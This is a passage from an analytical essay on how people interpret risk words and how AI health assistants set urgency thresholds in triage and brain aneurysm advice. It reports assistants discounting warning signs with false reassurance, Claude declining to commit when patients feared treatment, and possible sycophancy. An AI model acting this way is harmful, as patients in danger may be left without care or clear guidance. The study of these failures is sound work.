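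Kim and colleagues found the opposite for first-person hedges. Within the group that saw them, people reported searching the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of plain ones. People seem to look elsewhere after a short admission of doubt, but may be satisfied with a detailed account of it. Villavicencio and colleagues suggested that the diagram let people judge reliability without outside sources. That would be good if the scores were dependable, but the researchers deliberately did not select answers for the quality of their scores, and such scores are often overconfident even when the answer is wrong. The displays also differed in appearance, so the amount of detail may not have caused the difference.

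Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built U-Lens, a system that ranks the questionable parts of a long answer, explains the concern about each and suggests what the reader could do about it. In a test with 18 people, it made checking more efficient than confidence markers alone did.

Readers of different languages also see different levels of confidence in an assistant's hedges. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had GPT-5 mini write hedged answers in seven languages and asked native speakers how confident the model seemed in each. On average, English readers gave a range of 39 to 61%, Italian readers 47 to 69% and Japanese readers 34 to 60%. Italian and Hindi readers saw more confidence than others in the most doubtful phrases, and Japanese readers saw less than others in the most certain ones. Only seven to ten people rated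 the answers in each language, and some of the variation may come from the model's writing, since the phrases differed between languages.

### Why the same word can sound likelier when the harm is worse

People can interpret the same word for the size of a danger differently depending on what the danger is. In an experiment from Weber and Hilton's *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), people imagined a doctor using the same phrase, such as "slight chance", about warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer, then estimated the probability the doctor had in mind. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* reports that their estimates depended partly on how common the condition was and partly on how bad it was. This second influence, called the severity effect, leads people to take the same word to mean a higher chance when the harm is worse.

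The two influences can work against each other, because severe conditions are often rarer than mild ones. That may be why people in the studies pooled by Andreadis and colleagues gave "rare" severe events slightly lower probabilities than "rare" mild ones, the opposite of the severity effect.

Weber and Hilton suggested that people give probability words higher values for severe events because worry might draw their attention to higher probabilities. In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert proposed politeness as the explanation instead. People often soften unwelcome remarks with words like "possibly". Someone who tells a colleague "you're possibly in the wrong meeting" is usually being polite rather than estimating a probability. A patient who thinks the doctor is being tactful will assume the real chance is higher than the word suggests, and patients are more likely to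 suspect tact when the news is bad.

To test this, Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and to imagine the same for deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France, so a difference in frequency could not explain the results. The sample included only people who considered deafness the worse news. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. They then judged whether the doctor had used the word out of uncertainty or tact. The table gives the average best-matching probability.

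| How people understood "possibly" | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor was unsure | 57% | 55% |
| The doctor was being tactful | 71% | 74% |
| Everyone | 59% | 67% |
| Share who thought it was tact | 17% | 60% |

Among people who understood the word in the same way, it made little difference whether the condition was deafness or insomnia. The overall gap arose because many more people thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness. If only 17% had thought so, as with insomnia, the average for deafness would have been about 58%. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions gave almost identical figures for them, 57% and 56%. If worry had caused the gap, it should have affected these people too, so their answers support the politeness explanation.

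This isn't conclusive, though, because participants judged the doctor's motive after rating the probabilities. Some may have settled on a high figure because they were worried and then chosen "tactful" to explain it.

Speakers seem to choose different words when they are trying to be polite. Most research has concerned listeners, as *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* points out. But *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?* reports three experiments in which participants picked a phrase to communicate a probability. Those who were trying to be polite conveyed a different size of risk from those who were trying to inform, so listeners have some reason to look for tact.

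It's less clear whether people expect tact from a chatbot. Someone who expects an assistant to soften bad news, as a doctor might, could find "a small risk of a bleed" more alarming than the assistant's figures justify. The same words could be less alarming to someone who expects the assistant to exaggerate every danger to avoid blame, as a few of Kim and colleagues' participants might have.

The severity effect can also distort a decision that otherwise follows the rule *p* > *c*/*L*. The loss *L* already includes severity, so someone who also raises *p* because the harm is severe counts severity twice, and may take precautions that their own threshold doesn't call for. But if the speaker was softening the news, raising *p* corrects for that.

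### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Two phrases can express the same probability but draw attention to different outcomes. "Unlikely" leads people to think about why something might not happen, while "a small chance" leads them to think about why it might. Psychologists call the first kind of phrase negative and the second positive.

The difference matters to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, because its standard terms for low probabilities are negative ones such as "unlikely". In *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020) compared those terms with positive alternatives. Both sets conveyed similar probabilities, but people who read the positive terms paid more attention to the event happening and made more cautious decisions. In a role-playing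 experiment, people who read the positive terms were less likely to skip a needed precaution. Participants trusted the positive terms more but considered the negative ones more useful for making a decision.

In that comparison, the phrasing alone changed how readily people took precautions, as if it had moved their threshold. Neither the perceived probability nor the stakes explain the difference. An assistant could have the same influence without using a word like "negligible", by choosing "it's unlikely to be serious" over "there's a small chance it's serious".

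Juanchich later ran eight more experiments, published in *Nature Climate Change* as *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025). In one, about 300 people (judging by the reported statistics) saw a graph of climate models' sea-level projections, which ranged from 0.3 to 1 metre, and chose the rise that a phrase described. For "unlikely", most chose a rise outside that range, either above 1 metre or below 0.1 metres. People did not often do this for "a small probability" or "a small possibility". A patient who hears that a complication is unlikely could similarly think it practically never happens, when the speaker meant that it happens to several patients in every hundred.

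In the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025), Juanchich gives the example of a 20% chance of extreme sea-level rise. Calling it "unlikely" may make people less willing to support preparations, even though communities cannot safely ignore a chance that large.

Verbal probabilities can also affect decisions when people understand them correctly. In a laboratory experiment, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025, *Words or Numbers?*) found that people valued uncertain options less when the chances were described in words rather than numbers. This held even for people who translated the words into the right numbers, so they seem to have disliked the vagueness itself. A patient might value a treatment less if told it is "likely" to work than if told it has a 70% chance of working. The effect appeared at medium to high probabilities, so the experiment doesn't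 show how people would respond to a word for a very small danger.

### Reassurance about chest pain

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg came closer to testing an assistant's reassurance in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026). In July 2025, they showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a fictional patient asked for health advice. In one, the patient had chest discomfort and asked whether to go to the emergency room. About half of the participants read advice to seek emergency care immediately, and the others read advice to manage acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely in the patient's circumstances. The researchers attributed the advice to a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT.

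Participants found the reassuring advice less credible, by 0.48 points on a five-point scale, and were less inclined to think that the patient should follow it, by 0.41 points on a four-point scale. The differences were only 0.20 and 0.16 points for advice about eating eggs to control cholesterol, where the unexpected advice was to keep full-fat dairy and cut carbohydrates. Overall, participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse's and 3.21 for ChatGPT's. But the reassuring advice did not lose significantly more credibility when it came from an AI.

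People may have been right to demand more of the advice about chest pain, since a mistake there could be fatal. Surprise could also explain their reaction, because Landrum and colleagues chose the reflux advice for departing from what people expect. Participants did not reject the reassurance, though. When asked whether the patient should follow it, they answered about 3 on average, on a scale where 4 meant "definitely yes". But they were judging advice to a stranger, and might have been more cautious, or more eager for good news, about their own chest pain.

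Landrum and colleagues compared two recommendations, not two ways of describing the same risk. Researchers testing the effect of "negligible" or "nothing to worry about" would have to give people the same facts from the same assistant, with and without the phrase, and see whether they still took the precaution. None of the experiments described here did that, and together they don't predict the result. The research on "unlikely" suggests that a phrase directing attention away from the danger would make people less cautious, but the research on politeness and chest pain suggests that people might discount the phrase, particularly when the possible harm is severe.

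## "Not clearly life-threatening right now": emergency advice from ChatGPT Health

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for health questions. One of its uses is triage, or sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Triage advice always involves a threshold. Telling someone to see a doctor tomorrow means treating the danger of waiting as too small to justify going to the emergency room tonight. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues put 960 questions to ChatGPT Health within days of its launch (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

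The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They then made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race and sex and by including or omitting two details: a remark from a friend or relative about how serious the problem was, and an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. In every prompt, they told ChatGPT Health to give a short explanation and choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now).

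Three physicians set the reference answers using clinical guidelines. They assigned a single level of urgency to half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half. The table covers the vignettes with a single correct answer.

| Reference answer | Replies | Correct | Too little urgency | Too much urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
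| B: see a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency room | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 replies to emergencies, advising less urgent care than the reference answer called for. Each time, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged the patient in 83 of its 128 replies to non-urgent cases, mostly by recommending an appointment the physicians thought unnecessary, but it sent none of those patients to the emergency room.

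The 51.6% figure comes from only four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a shortage of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When the researchers later tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), ChatGPT Health got all 128 replies right. The under-triage rate across both sets is 17%. One of the journal's reviewers said the system therefore seemed to do better in emergencies than the paper first suggested, and that 960 prompts do not amount to 960 separate tests if most of the variations leave the answer unchanged. In reply, Ramaswamy and colleagues conceded that the emergency sample was small but maintained that the failures in it were "not ambiguous".

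### Warning signs named and then discounted

The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, the patient's blood oxygen was low, carbon dioxide was slightly raised, and peak flow (how fast someone can breathe out) was about 62% of their best. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, that combination indicates impending respiratory failure.

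ChatGPT Health did flag the carbon dioxide result as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but added that the "findings don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". In a reply to the version without test results, it described the attack as "not clearly life-threatening right now".

That last phrase could mean that the danger is uncertain or that it is modest. Uncertainty is no reason to wait. An attack with a 2% chance of becoming fatal overnight isn't clearly life-threatening, yet most people would go to hospital for it. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which treated a danger it had not ruled out as too small to act on that night. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the reviewers that the model seemed to be "waiting for the emergency to become undeniable".

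The ketoacidosis errors look different, since all five came from the version with test results and ChatGPT Health made none when it had only the symptoms. One of the five replies described the patient's potassium and creatinine as "currently okay, which is reassuring", but those normal results don't make ketoacidosis safe to leave until tomorrow. The researchers thought the model was confusing ketoacidosis with ordinary high blood sugar, which would be a medical mistake rather than a high threshold for action. The asthma replies fit a high threshold better, because in them the model interpreted the warning sign correctly and then gave it little weight. Even there, a language model's explanation is not always a reliable account of how it reached its answer.

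### Choosing between two acceptable answers

The scenarios with two acceptable answers are better evidence of an implied threshold than the errors are. In 12 of the scenarios, the physicians accepted either seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or going to the emergency room. These included a suspected blood clot in the leg, possible appendicitis, and a hot, swollen joint that might be infected. In the 384 replies to these scenarios, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time.

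None of those choices was an error by the study's own standard. For the patient with the swollen joint, going to the emergency room takes an evening and may bring a large bill, while waiting a day risks an infection damaging the joint. Physicians who knew the medicine and had read the guidelines considered both courses reasonable, so medical knowledge alone doesn't decide between them. Choosing to wait means treating *p* × *L*, the average harm that going now would prevent, as smaller than *c*, the burden of going.

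A single choice of this kind reveals little, but roughly 280 out of 384 show a consistent lean. "Preference" here means only that lean, and doesn't require the system to want anything. There is no neutral percentage to compare it with, since careful doctors might send anywhere from very few to all of these patients to hospital. We also can't tell from the choices whether the system assumed a low probability of harm or applied a high threshold, because either would produce the same letter.

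ChatGPT Health leaned towards less care when the choice was between a doctor's appointment and the emergency room, but not when it was between milder levels, such as seeing a doctor within weeks or within 24 to 48 hours. Across all the vignettes with two acceptable answers, it chose the less urgent one 60.8% of the time. By subtraction, it did so in only about 13 of the 96 replies where the choice was between milder levels. In 15 of those 96, it recommended the emergency room, which was more urgent than either acceptable answer.

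A system that treated an appointment as a small burden and an emergency visit as a large one could produce that pattern. Ramaswamy and colleagues favoured another explanation, a bias towards the middle of the scale, perhaps because extreme cases are scarce in the training data. We can't tell from a letter which explanation is right. Either way, a patient who reads only "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" doesn't learn that a physician could reasonably have sent them to hospital straight away.

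### What changed the advice and what didn't

Remarks from friends and relatives affected ChatGPT Health's recommendations in these borderline cases. It departed from its usual recommendation for the vignette in 8 of 240 replies (3.3%) without such a remark and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". Of those 32 replies, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted.

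The study's summary attributes this to people playing symptoms down, but some of the remarks were false alarms. Of the 40 shifts with and without a remark, just over half (21) were towards less urgent care. The remarks evidently made the recommendation less stable, but there is weaker evidence that they made it less cautious. They also had no significant effect on under-triage in the urgent and emergency cases with a single correct answer.

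Obstacles to getting care mattered less. When the patient mentioned problems with insurance, transport or work, the share of shifted recommendations rose from 7.1% to 9.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An assistant that tried to apply each patient's own threshold would do nearly the reverse, giving more weight to a lack of insurance than to a friend's guess. The guess is weak evidence about the probability of harm, whereas a patient without insurance faces a higher *c* and so has a higher threshold. Many doctors would object that an emergency is just as urgent for someone who can't easily afford care. On that view the system was right to ignore the obstacle, but the threshold is then the medical profession's rather than the patient's.

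ChatGPT Health also has a banner that links to the US suicide and crisis helpline, and this safeguard has its own threshold. In a case about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when the prompt gave only symptoms and in none of the 16 when it included normal blood tests. ChatGPT Health recommended the same urgency for both versions. Normal blood tests don't show whether someone is at risk of suicide, so no sensible threshold could explain the difference.

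### The same emergencies without a forced letter

People don't normally ask a chatbot to answer with one letter. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much that requirement affected the results. They gave the 60 original vignettes, without the variations, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In some tests they used the original prompt. In others they rewrote the case as a patient might describe it, keeping the same facts, and asked for either an ordinary reply or a single letter. Two AI models then converted the ordinary replies into letters.

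The format made a modest difference across all 60 vignettes, with accuracy between 78.7% and 84.4%, but a large difference on the four emergency vignettes. The table shows how many of 12 replies sent the patient to the emergency room. Where it gives two numbers, the two AI judges disagreed.

| Emergency vignette | Original prompt, one letter | Patient's wording, ordinary reply | Patient's wording, one letter |
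|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Under-triage overall | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

Ordinary replies therefore produced a rate close to the original 51.6%, but they were less alarming than that figure suggests. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The four-letter scale has no level for same-day care. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they scored this advice as C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Every ordinary reply that counted as under-triage was scored C.

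About 60% of the ordinary replies to the full set of vignettes made more urgent care conditional on something the patient would have to check or watch for, according to a keyword count. In 37% of the replies, the model asked the patient at least one question. A letter can't record these conditions or questions. Unlike a letter, conditional advice such as "Go to the emergency department if your glucose is above 250" also gives the patient a threshold they can check, although the assistant has still chosen the number.

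The answer format does not always shift results in the same direction. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 replies when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. In the first version of their paper, the team concluded that natural conversation corrects the models' triage, but they withdrew this as a general claim after the larger experiment pointed the other way.

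The replication also has limits as a challenge to the original study. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in Australia. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in their basic form, so the replication's rates should be compared with 25%, a figure based on only four replies. And because every format produced new replies, the experiment can't show whether the advice changed or the judges scored it differently.

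### What the makers and the researchers replied

OpenAI raised a similar objection to the original study. According to Gizmodo, a spokesperson said that the study evaluated immediate triage decisions and that further safety improvements were coming. The objection has some force, since a chatbot that can ask whether the inhaler is still working may change its advice depending on the answer.

A peer reviewer had already suggested that Ramaswamy and colleagues let the system answer freely. They kept the lettered answers to make scoring reproducible, and listed the format as a limitation. They also argued that real conversations were unlikely to go better, because their vignettes were complete and well organised, while real patients leave things out, as participants did in Bean and colleagues' trial. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release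 from the researchers' hospital, adds that the team plans to test updated versions and does not want people to abandon such tools.

The replication suggests that 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. It also suggests that an assistant has no single implied threshold for researchers to measure, because the apparent threshold changes when the same patient asks for a one-letter answer instead of a paragraph.

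Other findings hold up better. In the asthma case without test results, ChatGPT Health recommended less than emergency care in 15 of 16 replies, and the six other models usually did the same in every format. An independent physician with emergency experience, who reviewed a sample of the replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues, did not agree that this patient had to go to the emergency room. The models recognised the asthma attack and recommended prompt care, so the dispute seems to be about how much danger justifies an emergency visit.

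ChatGPT Health's preference for the less urgent of two acceptable answers also remains, at least when it must choose one letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues counted either acceptable answer as correct, so their accuracy figures don't show which one the models chose. If it had been free to answer in ordinary prose, ChatGPT Health might have recommended seeing a doctor tomorrow and listed the signs that would mean going to hospital tonight.

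### Newer tests and other assistants

OpenEvidence, an assistant made for physicians, did better on the original vignettes when Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested it in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*. It under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, a figure reported in a separate study of psychiatric cases, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026).

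The psychiatric study used 112 vignettes and a similar four-level scale. The 15 chatbots under-triaged the case in 23 of 415 replies to emergency vignettes (5.5%), each time advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The explanations in these replies resembled ChatGPT Health's remarks about speaking in full sentences. The chatbots often recognised that a person could no longer look after themselves, but noted that they had no suicide plan or were not violent. One vignette described a severely depressed single parent who had stopped feeding and supervising three young children. The chatbot that under-triaged it gave more weight to the parent's lack of intent to self-harm than to the danger to the children.

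The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 of these errors, but they did so in 95.6% of all replies, so the rating didn't help identify the errors. ChatGPT Health's confidence scores were hardly more useful. They averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for vignette difficulty. A user can't rely on such a score to tell that a case was borderline.

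Unlike ChatGPT Health in its emergency cases, these chatbots nearly always erred towards caution, with 763 of their 786 errors recommending more urgent care than the reference answer. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked the cases in similar orders and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels of urgency. GPT-5.4 missed none of its 28 emergencies but gave the right level to only 7 of the 28 cases that needed care within 24 to 48 hours. Llama 4 Maverick got 26 of those 28 right but missed six emergencies.

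The researchers also worked out a fixed rule for each chatbot that converted its letters into better ones. When they applied these rules to reworded versions of the same cases, average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and no chatbot missed more emergencies than before. The chatbots therefore had information about urgency that was lost because of their own thresholds. It is unknown whether the rules would work on new cases.

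*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in July 2026 with 150 questions about breathing and lung problems. The models answered in ordinary prose, and physicians scored the replies on a five-level scale that included same-day care. If the advice was conditional, the physicians scored the part that applied to the symptoms in the question. This design avoids the main weaknesses of the four-letter format, though the models still had only one turn to answer.

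| Model | Under-triage, 50 high-risk questions | Under-triage, all 150 | Over-triage, all 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 22% | 13.3% | 7.3% |

Grok 4.1 did at least as badly as the other models on both missed emergencies and false alarms. A higher threshold alone would have led it to miss more emergencies but raise fewer false alarms. It also recognised all the essential warning signs in only 68% of the high-risk questions, against 88% for ChatGPT-5.5. So it probably missed emergencies because it was worse at identifying which patients were in danger, and changing its threshold alone would not fix that. Xiao and colleagues found major safety errors, which included false reassurance despite warning signs and unsafe advice about medicines, in 3.3% of ChatGPT-5.5's replies and 10.0% of Grok's.

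### Whose threshold the correct answer contains

All of these error rates depend on a reference answer, which also contains a risk threshold. The three physicians in the original study were among its authors and worked from 85 guideline citations covering 58 professional bodies. They agreed closely, which shows that they applied a consistent standard but not that patients or other doctors would share it. The independent physician in the replication reviewed 15 contested replies and chose an urgency level within the reference range for only six.

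Researchers can also build a risk threshold into a vignette without stating it. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the same reference answer for both versions of each emergency. For the asthma patient, that answer was still the emergency room in the version without test results, although that version omitted the raised carbon dioxide that made the case so worrying.

Weilnhammer and colleagues measured how much it matters who sets the standard. They had an AI model write each vignette to fit a planned level of urgency, had a psychiatrist check it, and asked 50 clinicians to rate the cases independently. Two clinicians who rated the same case agreed 63.1% of the time. When the clinicians as a group disagreed with the planned level, they mostly wanted more urgent care. Among the cases with a clear majority view, the chatbots' over-triage rate was 36.1% by the planned levels and 23.1%, about a third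 lower, by the clinicians' ratings.

How bad each kind of error is depends on whom it affects. The patient bears most of the harm from a missed emergency, or the children do in the case of the depressed parent. A needless visit affects more people. The patient loses time, may worry, and may get a bill, while other patients wait longer and an insurer or health service covers part of the expense. Someone with good insurance could reasonably want a lower threshold for going to hospital than the service that has to treat everyone. Someone without insurance might want a higher one.

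Ramaswamy and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both consider under-triage the more serious error, and few people would disagree. But setting a threshold requires knowing how much more serious it is. In the psychiatric study, the 763 over-triaged replies would outweigh the 23 missed emergencies unless one miss was at least 33 times as bad as one needless escalation. The vignettes were spread evenly over the four levels, and emergencies are probably rarer in ordinary use, which would push the ratio higher. Many people would accept a ratio of 33 or far more when a life is at stake, but their answer could depend on whether a needless escalation meant a wasted phone call or a night in a crowded emergency department. The physicians who set the reference answers in these studies made that comparison without putting a number on it, and the researchers did not ask patients to make it.

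## The same brain aneurysm described by patients with different fears

The patients in the ChatGPT Health vignettes never said whether they would rather risk a wasted trip to hospital or a missed emergency. Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, gave assistants something closer to that information, using real cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery wall that may burst or may never cause trouble. Treatment can prevent a rupture but can also injure the patient, so two people with identical scans may sensibly choose differently. If an assistant applies the patient's threshold rather than its own, its advice should sometimes change when the patient's priorities change.

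### Two dangers to compare

*The unruptured intracranial aneurysm treatment score* (Etminan, Brown and colleagues, 2015) reports that about 3% of adults have an unruptured brain aneurysm. Doctors can monitor it with regular scans or close it off. In coiling, they pass a thin tube through an artery and pack the aneurysm with metal coils. In clipping, they open the skull and pinch the aneurysm shut with a clip.

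Narayan and colleagues' companion paper, *Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations* (2026), gives the chance of rupture as about 0.5 to 1% a year. Coiling and similar procedures cause complications in 4.96% of patients and kill 0.30%, while 13.9% of patients have a poor neurological outcome after open surgery. A rupture is much more dangerous than either treatment. *Is the unruptured intracranial aneurysm treatment score (UIATS) sensitive enough* (Hernández-Durán, Mielke and colleagues, 2020) cites death rates after rupture of up to 43% immediately and 57% within six months.

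These figures can support either choice. In *Scanxiety and quality of life around follow-up imaging*, a study of people having regular scans, the typical patient had a 0.9% chance of a rupture within five years. At a death rate of 57%, waiting five years carries about a 0.5% risk of death, compared with 0.30% from coiling, so someone who mainly wants to stay alive could choose coiling. But a complication from coiling is more than five times as likely as a rupture in those five years, so someone who mainly fears being injured by a procedure could choose to wait. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups of patients and not every complication does lasting damage.

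The rule *p* × *L* > *c* needs a small change here, because the precaution is a gamble too. If treatment has a probability *q* of causing a loss *K*, its average cost is *q* × *K*, and treatment makes sense when

*p* × *L* > *q* × *K*, or equivalently *p* > *q* × *K*/*L*.

A patient who dreads surgery gives *K* a higher value, which raises the threshold for treatment, while one who dreads a rupture gives *L* a higher value, which lowers it. Fear can also be a harm in itself, since the decision to wait already harms someone who worries about a rupture every day.

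Specialists make some allowance for patients' fears. Etminan and colleagues' score, which 69 specialists helped to develop or check, adds up points for and against treatment. If the totals differ by two points or fewer, doctors can support either course. Hernández-Durán and colleagues' list of the score's factors shows that "reduced quality of life due to fear of rupture" counts in favour of treatment, but fear of the procedure doesn't count against it. Fear of rupture is worth two points, which is enough to turn some cases where doctors could support either course into recommendations to treat.

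### Sixty-seven cases in four voices

Narayan and colleagues took 67 cases from 2025 at a hospital service in Melbourne. A team of specialists had advised observation for 49 of the patients, coiling for 10 and clipping for 8. The researchers wrote four versions of each case with the same clinical facts. One was in a clinician's voice and another was a neutral account in the patient's voice. The other two added a closing statement that the patient was anxious, either about having treatment or about leaving the aneurysm untreated. The researchers ran each version five times on each of ChatGPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, for a total of 4,020 runs, and used the majority answer.

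Each cell in the table gives the number of cases in which the model recommended observation, recommended treatment, and declined to commit.

| Version of the case | ChatGPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's voice | 38 / 29 / 0 | 44 / 23 / 0 | 35 / 32 / 0 |
| Patient, neutral | 38 / 29 / 0 | 39 / 24 / 4 | 42 / 21 / 4 |
| Patient fears treatment | 37 / 29 / 1 | 39 / 15 / 13 | 42 / 24 / 1 |
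| Patient fears leaving it untreated | 35 / 32 / 0 | 41 / 19 / 7 | 41 / 20 / 6 |

When the researchers compared pairs of versions, 78 to 97% of the definite recommendations stayed the same, including the type of treatment. In all four versions, ChatGPT recommended treatment significantly more often than the specialists did.

Claude's answers changed most clearly in response to fear. It declined to commit in 13 cases when the patient feared treatment, compared with 4 in the neutral version. ChatGPT recommended coiling in 28 cases when the patient feared leaving the aneurysm alone, compared with 21 in the neutral version. Only three of those seven extra cases were changes from waiting to treatment. The other four were changes from one treatment, clipping, to another.

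Having a neutral patient describe the case instead of a clinician changed the advice at least as much as fear did. Gemini stopped recommending treatment in seven cases and never did the reverse. ChatGPT switched from clipping to coiling in seven cases and Gemini in six, with no switches the other way. These patients expressed no preference or emotion, so the models may choose gentler options when a patient seems to be asking. A doctor who tests an assistant with a clinical summary could therefore see different advice from what the patient gets at home.

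### Away from the specialists

When anxiety changed one definite recommendation into another, the new answer matched the specialists' advice 10 times and failed to match it 18 times. Narayan and colleagues conclude that anxiety tends to move models away from expert consensus, but the evidence is weak. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five. Random changes would probably lean away from the specialists anyway, because the models initially agreed with them in about two-thirds of cases, and a random change is more likely to break a match than to create one. The models' answers do vary at random, since in the companion paper five runs of the same clinician's prompt gave the same answer every time in only 81 to 84% of cases.

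The standard is also a problem, because the researchers compared all four versions with the same team decision, although two versions contained information that the team mostly didn't have. The hospital files recorded anxiety about the aneurysm for only three of the 67 patients, and a strong preference for observation for one. If fear of a rupture can properly tip a balanced case, as the specialists' score allows, an assistant that departs from the team's decision by recommending treatment to a frightened patient may be giving a better answer.

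In ten cases, all three models recommended treatment and the team chose observation. Each time, the team had relevant information that was missing from the prompt, such as a patient's dementia or severe heart disease. The published agreement rates suggest that ChatGPT favoured treatment against the team's advice in 14 cases in the clinician's version, and these ten were among them. Missing facts may therefore explain ChatGPT's lean towards treatment as much as a lower threshold does. This hospital's specialists were also fairly cautious about treating. In the 40 cases where the international score gave a clear answer, the score favoured treatment for 21 patients, while the team favoured it for 13.

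### Respecting a preference or pleasing the user

The shifts may have occurred because the models were respecting the patient's values, much as UK law has expected doctors to do since Montgomery v Lanarkshire. Narayan and colleagues instead favour sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The two can look alike. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of how assistants use personal information, defines sycophancy about values as consistently taking the user's side in moral or social dilemmas whatever the context. A doctor who respects a patient's values may also take the patient's side, but only after considering the context.

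Both explanations predict more advice to wait when the patient fears treatment, and more advice to treat when the patient fears a rupture. The results mostly don't fit. No model recommended waiting more often when the patient feared treatment, and in three cases that Gemini had previously left undecided, it now recommended the treatment the patient feared. When the patient feared a rupture, Claude recommended treatment less often. Only ChatGPT shifted towards treatment, which such a patient presumably wanted, but the shift was three cases and could easily be chance.

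Claude's reaction to fear of treatment was probably not due to chance. In ten cases it went from recommending treatment to declining to commit, and it never went the other way. Narayan and colleagues call this "algorithmic risk aversion" that fails patients when they most need guidance. They blame Anthropic's training method, which their study did not test. When the patient feared a rupture, Claude changed none of its 39 recommendations to wait, which weakens the kinder interpretation that it was leaving an open decision to the patient. A model that gave equal weight to both fears would have changed some of them, and so would a model that merely agreed with people. Claude seems to have favoured doing less by default, and fear of treatment reinforced that default.

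Gemini changed its tone more than its advice. It opened with empathy in 85% of replies to patients who feared a rupture, compared with 40% for those who feared treatment, and it used more confident wording and fewer hedges with the first group. Narayan and colleagues consider this the most worrying form of sycophancy they found. But Gemini recommended observation in 41 of the cases where patients feared a rupture, one fewer than in the neutral version, so it usually told them the opposite of what they presumably hoped to hear. The danger is instead that sympathy and confidence could lead a patient to accept a debatable threshold as medical fact.

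### Why a fear is not a threshold

A patient who says "I'm terrified of the operation" could mean that they would rather risk an early death than live with a disability. That is a judgement about *K* and *L*, and it should affect the advice. The same sentence could come from a patient who believes that coiling kills one patient in ten. This patient has the wrong value for *q*, and an assistant that deferred to the fear would leave the mistake uncorrected. The wording doesn't show which patient is speaking, so an assistant has to ask. Narayan and colleagues' test allowed only a single reply, so the models could not have used the answer.

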